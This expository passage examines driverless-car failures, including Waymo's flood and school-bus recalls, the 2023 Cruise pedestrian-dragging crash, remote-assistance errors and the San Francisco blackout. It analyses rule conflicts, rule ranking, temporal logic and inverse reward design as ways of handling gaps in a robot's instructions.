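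A month later, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta. One stalled with water almost up to its headlights, and another took a newspaper reporter through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. The new restrictions had not kept the cars out of floods, possibly because the Atlanta streets were not fast enough for them to apply or because the controls reacted too late.

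Waymo still had to provide a permanent fix, and NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required the company to describe it in an amended report. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September after software updates that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). It also changed its weather alerts and how its cars adjust their routes around water, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported that by October, Waymo said it had fixed the problems. It isn't clear whether these updates are the final remedy for the recall. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough, because the car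 in April had detected the water.

Heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November caused a different problem. Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic, as Engadget reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but it didn't pause service until around 11 a.m., after cars had become stuck. Stopping in shallow water is much better than being swept into a creek, but a stopped car can still obstruct an ambulance. Operators have to take cars off the road before the streets flood, so they will sometimes cancel rides for floods that don't happen.

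### Testing in snow before offering rides

Companies have more time to prepare for snow than for a flash flood, because they know which cities will get snow and roughly when. Waymo tested its cars in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada before it offered rides in any snowy city. By October 2025 it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow. It practised extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice, on closed courses, and simulated rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Its software learned to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface.

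Driving tens of thousands of miles is enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If snow caused a dangerous mistake an average of once every 100,000 miles, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Simulation can add many more miles, but only with the kinds of snow and ice that engineers know how to simulate.

Waymo gathered more experience the following winter by driving in slush and snow in six locations, including New York, Detroit, Denver and Philadelphia. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes some practical problems the company worked on. Cold weather affects how electric cars should charge, cities clear and close their roads differently, and a snowbank may block the place where a passenger wants to get out. In Philadelphia, the cars drove themselves with a person at the wheel.

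Denver's winter was unusually warm and dry, so Waymo relied partly on data from snowier places, as Fish reported in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). The company argued that whatever one car learns benefits the whole fleet. The argument is plausible for how wheels grip ice, which is much the same anywhere, but less so for where a particular city's ploughs leave the snow.

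Waymo removed the backup drivers in Denver that summer and at first carried only its own employees, according to CBS News' *Waymo enters second phase of testing in Denver*. By December 2026, Denver was its northernmost service area. The winter of 2026–27 will be the first in which its cars drive there without anyone at the wheel. Waymo sets rules for when its cars may operate in local winter conditions. How often it has to suspend the service will be a useful measure, because a low crash rate would be less impressive if the cars didn't drive when it snowed.

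Tesla and Waymo are also bringing robotaxis to Detroit, where WJR expects the changeable weather to test Tesla's cameras against Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar. The results won't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies' software and operating rules differ too. A fairer test would be to train two versions of one company's software, one using only cameras and the other also using lidar and radar, and run both on the same snowy drives.

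## What happens when a driving rule is written without its exceptions?

The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood and still drove into it. In the autumn of 2025, other Waymo cars detected stopped school buses, slowed or stopped for them, and then drove past while the buses were still signalling. When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver turns on flashing red lights and extends an arm with a stop sign. Traffic in both directions generally has to stop and wait until the signals end, because a child may step out from in front of the bus.

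NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one such incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a driverless car approached the right side of a bus from a side street on 22 September. The car stopped, then steered round the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its entire left side. It passed near children who were getting off.

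### Two reasonable rules

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA that December. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses and public buses. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

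Written out as rules, the two instructions might be:

- **Stopping rule:** stop for a school bus that is signalling, and stay stopped until the signals end.
- **Keep-clear rule:** if you are in the way of a priority vehicle, move.

Neither rule looks wrong on its own. The stopping rule is the law. The keep-clear rule is ordinary courtesy, and a driverless car needs it more than most cars do, because a stopped robotaxi can trap a bus trying to pull out. An engineer who checked either rule alone would probably think of cases where it works. The rules conflict in only one of four situations.

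| | Car calculates that it is not in the way | Car calculates that it is in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Bus not signalling** | Drive normally | Move |
| **Bus signalling** | Stay stopped | Stopping rule: stay. Keep-clear rule: move |

The keep-clear rule lacked the exception "unless a school bus is signalling you to stop". That exception is easy to overlook because a school bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to go anywhere, so no car can be in its way. If the software always recognised that, keeping clear would conflict with stopping for the school bus only when another priority vehicle was involved, such as a public bus stuck behind the car.

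### How a change in one component exposed a gap in another

The keep-clear features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing a priority vehicle.

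Suppose the old predictions made that mistake once in 100,000 encounters with a signalling bus, and the new ones made it once in 1,000. A fleet that meets 500 signalling buses a day would go from one conflict every 200 days to one every two days, even though neither rule had changed. The new predictions could still be better on average, because signalling school buses are a tiny share of all road users.

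Separate tests of each stage of the software could easily have missed this problem. The prediction stage was wrong about a rare case, and the planning stage followed its instructions, given that prediction. To find the problem before release, Waymo would have had to test the whole system with a simulated school bus and repeat the test for every new version, including versions that changed nothing about buses. The school holiday probably made the problem harder to find, since schools had been closed for much of the summer and recent drives would have included few loading buses.

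Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a signalling school bus, and it includes other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

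The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 automated driving systems, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

### The violations that came after the update

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place to solve the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had recorded five more violations by 20 November. The update didn't reach the last cars until 17 November, so those five violations don't show that it failed.

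Later violations are stronger evidence. The district's police chief told Fox Business that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students were boarding (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the school year began in August.

In December the district also lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said there were another two or three violations afterwards.

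A test like this can show whether the cars recognise the lights and stop arms on different models of bus, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare mistake. If each car had approached a signalling bus every two minutes, the two cars would have made 240 approaches in four hours, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 approaches would have had a 79% chance of never appearing. A car park also lacks the traffic that might lead a car's software to infer that it is blocking somebody.

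The missing priority may never have been the only cause. Hafezizadeh said that some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, whereas the recall concerns cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too early. Atlanta's schools reported six cases between May and November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of them happened before the August release, the new predictions can't have caused it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly on 12 January 2026 and passed the bus only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, an error that correct priorities can't fix.

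The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. This would have temporarily restricted the cars' operational design domain, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the November update was sufficient.

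### Are the cars better than human drivers around school buses?

Waymo mainly defends its cars by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had made the cars perform better than humans around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

Human drivers set a low standard for stopping at school buses. Cameras on all of Austin's school buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. In the 12 January incident, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

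Comparing the rates requires knowing how many signalling buses each group met. Human drivers in Austin would have made roughly 3,500 illegal passes in the half of the school year when Waymo's cars made 24. Waymo's cars would have done as well as human drivers if they made up about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a signalling bus. That seems a large share for a company whose national fleet was about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, although robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road than private cars do. So Waymo's cars may well have done worse than people over those months as a whole, but Peña's claim covers only the period after the update and could still be true.

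Some passes may also be more dangerous than others. Waymo told Fox Business that its records showed its cars proceeding cautiously when no one was present, and it wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed a bus. But according to NPR, the district described a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Drivers have to wait even when the road looks empty partly because the bus hides any child directly in front of it, and it hides that child from a self-driving car's cameras and lidar too.

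A favourable comparison with human drivers would support letting the cars stay on the road, but it wouldn't show that the update fixed the fault. That requires comparing the cars' performance before and after the update.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

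Most of the incidents came after the update, but that period was also much longer, so the monthly rate may still have fallen. Suppose there were 40 incidents, 15 in the two months before Waymo finished the update and 25 in the following year. The rate would have fallen from 7.5 a month to about 2. NHTSA's public notice doesn't show the real total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation.

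Waymo's reply has gaps too. Schools close for the summer, and a car is cited only if somebody records the violation. The absence of citations is good evidence in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but weaker evidence in cities where few buses do. Most likely, the update removed one cause and left others, some of which Waymo may have fixed by the spring.

### An officer hidden by traffic

A school bus's signals and a police officer directing traffic both override the usual rule that a car may drive on when the road is clear. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop but then lost sight of the officer. According to TecnoAndroid's description of the account Waymo filed with NHTSA (recall 26E087), the car had halted at the stop line when crossing traffic hid the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind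 a large obstruction.

TecnoAndroid infers that the software kept no memory of the signal. It may be right, but the software could also have stored the signal and treated it as expired after a few seconds without detecting the officer. Either way, the car went because it detected nothing in its path. The officer, standing in the junction, may have been able to see the vehicle that the car couldn't. An officer's signal is most valuable when it contradicts what the car's sensors show, so software that discards the signal as soon as the way looks clear loses most of the signal's benefit.

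Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The school bus update had started about six weeks after the first known case, while this one took four months. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had solved the problem before it filed the notice.

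### Ranking the rules

One way to settle conflicts is to put the rules in order of importance. For a car waiting at a school bus, the order might be:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Don't pass a signalling school bus.
3. Don't obstruct priority vehicles.
4. Don't waste time.

The software compares its possible plans on the top rule. If they do equally well, it compares them on the next rule down, and so on until one plan does better. On the second rule, staying put beats driving past the bus, so the software never reaches the rule about obstruction. This works even if the prediction stage is wrong about what the bus will do, so a ranking would have made the faulty August predictions harmless here.

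A weighted sum, like the delivery robot's C = T + 1000H, is less reliable here than a ranking. Suppose passing a signalling bus adds a penalty of 50 points and obstructing a priority vehicle adds one point a second. The car will wait for 50 seconds and then drive past the bus, because waiting any longer would bring the larger penalty. Under a ranking, no amount of waiting can outweigh the violation of passing the bus.

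A car that strictly ranks collision risk above everything else will never leave its parking space, because almost any movement carries some tiny risk of a collision. Designers can tell the software to ignore small differences in risk, but this can produce contradictions. In this example, the software ignores differences of up to 10 in a million and then chooses the option with the shorter delay.

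| Plan | Collision risk per million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Creep forward | 8 | 10 seconds |
| Go at once | 16 | None |

Creeping beats waiting because it is quicker and their risks count as equal. Going at once beats creeping for the same reason. But waiting beats going at once because its risk is 16 lower, too large a difference to count as equal. Every plan loses to another, so the software has no best choice. Designers can avoid this by sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 0 to 9 and 10 to 19. The bands are arbitrary, since risks of 9 and 10 count as different while risks of 10 and 19 count as the same, but they let the software choose a plan.

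The order of priorities can also be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, of cars that could drive into freeway roadworks at speed, partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Often no single order suits every situation. Staying behind a double yellow line should normally rank above saving time, but most drivers would cross the line to get round a fallen tree once they could see that nothing was coming. Designers can write an exception for fallen trees, but then they are listing exceptions again.

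Ranking the rules reduces the work. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, any of which might conflict, and a single ordered list determines which rule takes priority in each pair. But it does this even for pairs nobody has considered, so some of the results will be bad.

### Writing traffic rules in logic

Engineers can also translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "until". Its main benefit is that it forces the writer to state how long an instruction lasts. Let s mean "an officer signals this car to stop", e mean "the car enters the junction", and g mean "an officer signals this car to go". Two versions of the rule about officers are:

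always (if s, then not e)

always (if s, then not e until g)

They sound nearly the same in everyday English, but they differ when a lorry blocks the way. The times below are invented.

| Time | What the car detects | Without "until" | With "until" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Officer signals stop | Wait | Wait |
| 4 seconds | Lorry hides the officer | May go | Wait |
| 7 seconds | Officer visible again, facing the other way | May go | Wait |
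| 12 seconds | Officer waves the car on | May go | May go |

If TecnoAndroid's reading is correct, the car on 8 May behaved as though its rule lacked the word "until". The school bus rule also needs that word. Under Texas law, a driver may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car on, or the signals stop.

Once engineers have written the rules this way, a program can check millions of recorded or simulated drives for violations. It can also check whether the rules conflict by searching for a situation in which every available action breaks one of them. This search would find the conflict between the stopping rule and the keep-clear rule before any car met a bus. It would miss the conflict if the engineers had also written down the assumption that nobody can obstruct a bus with its stop arm out. That assumption seems sensible and is true of real buses, but Waymo's software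 made calculations that contradicted it.

Formal rules still depend on perception. The logic treats "an officer signals this car to stop" as simply true or false, but a trained model has to judge whether this is true from a few images of someone waving. Many legal terms are also vague. A program can't check whether a car is "impeding" a bus until somebody chooses a distance and a number of seconds, and any choice will be wrong on some streets.

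A rule to obey officers' instructions also needs exceptions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. He thinks companies will have to solve these cases one at a time as they come up, as human drivers do. That is probably true of many cases, but a company with thousands of cars can repeat a mistake many times before it installs a fix.

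Even the improved rule about officers is incomplete. If the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves without waving anyone on, the Waymo car will wait for ever. The obvious exception to add is "or until the officer has gone", but the car also loses sight of an officer who is behind a lorry. It can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the place where the officer stood. If it has a clear view of that place and nobody is there, the officer has probably left. If something blocks its view, it can't tell whether the officer has left and should keep waiting.

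## What should a driverless car do when it does not understand the scene?

A car that doesn't understand what is happening, for example because it has lost sight of a police officer, can wait, slow down, stop where it is, pull over, or ask a person for help. Each response is right in some situations and dangerous in others.

| Response | Where it helps | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | An unclear object far ahead, which the sensors need time to identify | Floodwater deep enough to carry the car away |
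| Stop in the lane | Someone may be lying in front of the car or under it | A railway line, a fast road in fog, or an ambulance's route |
| Pull over | A fault in the car on a busy road | Someone is under the car |
| Ask a person | A stationary car facing an odd row of cones | A hazard one second away, or a wrong answer |

A car that does not understand the scene may lack the information it needs to decide whether to pull over. For example, if it can't tell whether someone is underneath it, it can't tell whether pulling over is safe.

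Designers usually have the car stop in a state called a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the risk that remains after the car stops may not be the lowest possible. If the car has to pull over to stop, it must also drive through the scene it does not understand.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman reconstructed the crash from the two firms' reports.

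At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the lane next to the kerb. When the light turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into that crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

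| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
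| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car starts to move again |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent found that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at 8.2 metres per second and had 6.6 metres to stop. It needed to brake at about 5 m/s² if the brakes acted at once, or about 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. Most cars can manage either rate on a dry road. Instead, the car sped up slightly and took about half a second to command any braking.

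A human driver could hardly have reacted in 0.78 seconds, but would have had an earlier warning when the Nissan hit the woman. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 16 metres. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

Even earlier, 4.8 seconds before impact, the Cruise software's forecasts for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. The car had also accelerated by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with what followed. Koopman adds that the acceleration may have broken a California law that requires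 drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Why the car moved again

The car's response to a collision depended on where the impact was. Cruise explained that the software classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop and staying put.

The software judged the location of an impact partly from how it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand. It had tracked the woman poorly because the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar. Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). The last error came from the map, which did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane, the lane it was trying to reach.

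The car waited about a twentieth of a second before setting off, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the woman's body resisted its movement and one of its front wheels began to spin. The software detected the abnormal motion and slowed the car to a halt, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. This safeguard reduced the harm because it responds to abnormal motion whatever the cause. The woman survived with severe injuries.

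Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so under ISO 21448 this was an insufficiency rather than a malfunction. Cruise's design had separate responses for frontal and side impacts, but apparently none for an impact that the software could not locate with confidence.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. Cruise said that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the agency's investigation. The recall addressed only what a car does after a collision, but NHTSA had opened the investigation over a broader concern that Cruise's cars did not take enough care around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, noting that Cruise had gone out of business, and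 did not publish a finding on the broader concern.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not told the DMV about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, and expected officials to understand it without explanation, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. The evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead them. Still, the DMV could not judge whether the cars responded safely to a collision without knowing what the car had done.

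### Did anyone need to foresee it?

Cruise staff called the case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In internal discussions, they argued that nobody could reasonably expect another car to hit the woman and send her into the Cruise car's lane.

They were probably right that engineers would not have listed this sequence of events as a scenario. Koopman argues that the car had enough information to stay still without such a list. It had tracked a pedestrian a few feet away, and its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. It had then lost track of her and braked for an unidentified object, which its software treated as a possible person. Exponent itself wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable road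 user is, including anyone who might be underneath. That rule covers this crash without mentioning a second car, and it would also cover a cyclist who fell under the wheels.

Comparing the possible harms supports Koopman. Suppose dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for two minutes while a remote assistant looks at the video. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. After the car had hit an object that might have been a person, there were no grounds for assuming the chance was that low.

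Koopman's case is weaker for the seconds before the impact. Slowing down when a person has just been hit in the next lane is sensible, but slowing whenever two forecast paths cross would cause a lot of needless braking, because most of those people and cars miss each other. Staying still is also more dangerous on a fast road, where traffic may hit the stopped car from behind. People in San Francisco had complained for months about Cruise's cars stopping and blocking streets, and Koopman suggests this may have led the company to favour moving out of the way quickly.

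The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 behaved differently. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, the NTSB reports. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. However, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. Waymo doesn't explain in the letter what a car checks before it moves, which was the crucial step in the Cruise crash.

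### How a car asks a person for help

At Waymo, remote assistance consists mostly of a human assistant answering questions from the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. The assistant can watch and rewind live video from the car and see a three-dimensional picture of what its software has detected. The assistant can then answer the question, tell the car which lane to use, or propose a path for the software to evaluate.

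Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They watch a car only after it requests help. The software therefore has to recognise when it needs help. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because learned models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Once help is requested, the assistant can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene.

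Companies differ in how much control they give their remote staff. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the number of requests means little because its cars settle most of their questions before anyone replies. That objection is fair, but companies could instead publish how often a car had to wait for an answer and how often the answer was wrong.

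### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary account of 12 January 2026 shows the effect a wrong answer can have. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, which has two through-lanes each way. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

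The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave them outdated information, but neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines. Waymo says the typical delay from its American centres is about 0.15 seconds each way. The bus was still signalling when the car drove off, so a slightly old picture would also have shown the signals.

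The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The assistant may have seen four cars drive past and inferred that the bus wasn't signalling. The assistant may also have rushed, since Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy. The question also combined two things, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take one to two years.

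All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This assurance is more convincing when the car has its own information about the danger. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following an assistant's suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. But when a car asks whether a bus is signalling, it does so because its own information isn't good enough. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks whether a traffic light is red.

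The car does not have to treat the answer as certain, though. Suppose its software estimates a 90% chance that the bus is signalling, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is signalling is

0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

That is much too high for the car to drive past. A "No" from a second assistant would reduce it to about 0.1%, provided that the same problem, such as a blurred video, doesn't mislead both assistants. Asking twice would delay the car at the bus by only a few more seconds, but it would also give the assistants more work, which matters when many cars need help at the same time.

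### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were instructed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But they also sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

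Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

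Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out.

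At least three Waymo cars still got in the way of emergency services, SFCTA reports, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

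A fairly small increase in requests can cause long delays. If 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after half an hour | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | A few | Usually seconds |
| 50 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |

In practice the queue would eventually grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. But waiting cars also create new problems for others. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre. An assistant might have to move one car before another could leave, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

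Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service sooner, since the lights had been failing for hours. But the cars' design also contributed. Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car when an assistant will answer within seconds. The design seems to have relied on prompt answers, and it did not specify what a car should do when hundreds of others are requesting confirmation at the same time.

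### What Waymo changed after the outage

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark part of a city as having a power cut. Cars there can then account for dark lights and send fewer confirmation requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had also changed how its staff respond to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents. They would not say how many people it had added.

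Asking fewer questions should prevent a similar backlog, but each question gave a person a chance to catch a mistake. If the software is right at 99.9% of dark junctions and the cars cross 7,000 of them without asking, they will get about seven wrong. Waymo presumably has data on how often assistants corrected its cars at dark junctions, which would show how much safety it gave up, if any.

The new alert is also specific to traffic lights. Smoke, a parade or a failed map update could produce just as many requests for help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a more general measure in its letter to Markey. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more staff or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This can work without Zoox knowing why the cars need help, but only if it acts before they are stuck.

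The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their notices to avoid an area, but Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing. A state law required robotaxi companies to have a phone line by July 2026 on which first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds. That month, according to KQED, a city supervisor was asking for an explanation of another traffic breakdown involving Waymo cars, this one on 4 July.

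An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote assistance. That is sensible for one car, but if several hundred lost their connections at once, they would all need somewhere safe to stop on streets that ambulances and fire engines were trying to use.

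## Can a machine allow for gaps in its own instructions?

A driverless car requests help only when its software detects a problem, and a planner that treats its objective as complete can't detect that something is missing from it. The delivery robot that pushed past a wheelchair user compared a penalty of 6 with a penalty of 7, and its calculation made no allowance for either number being wrong.

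*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its objective as evidence of what its designer wanted. That evidence is strongest for the situations the designer had in mind and much weaker for others. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) gives the example of a car whose designer considered only clear weather and so didn't specify that it should slow down on wet roads. With inverse reward design, the car would allow for the possibility that the designer wanted it to slow down in the rain.

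### From the written objective to the intended one

The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they test:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)])

- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the situations the designer considered.
- w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, such as −1 for each square of dirt.
- w* is the list of weights that would express what the designer really wants.
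- ξ is a path, and φ(ξ) counts what the path contains, such as six squares of dirt. The product w* · φ(ξ) is the weighted sum that gives the path's true value.
- E is the average over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃.
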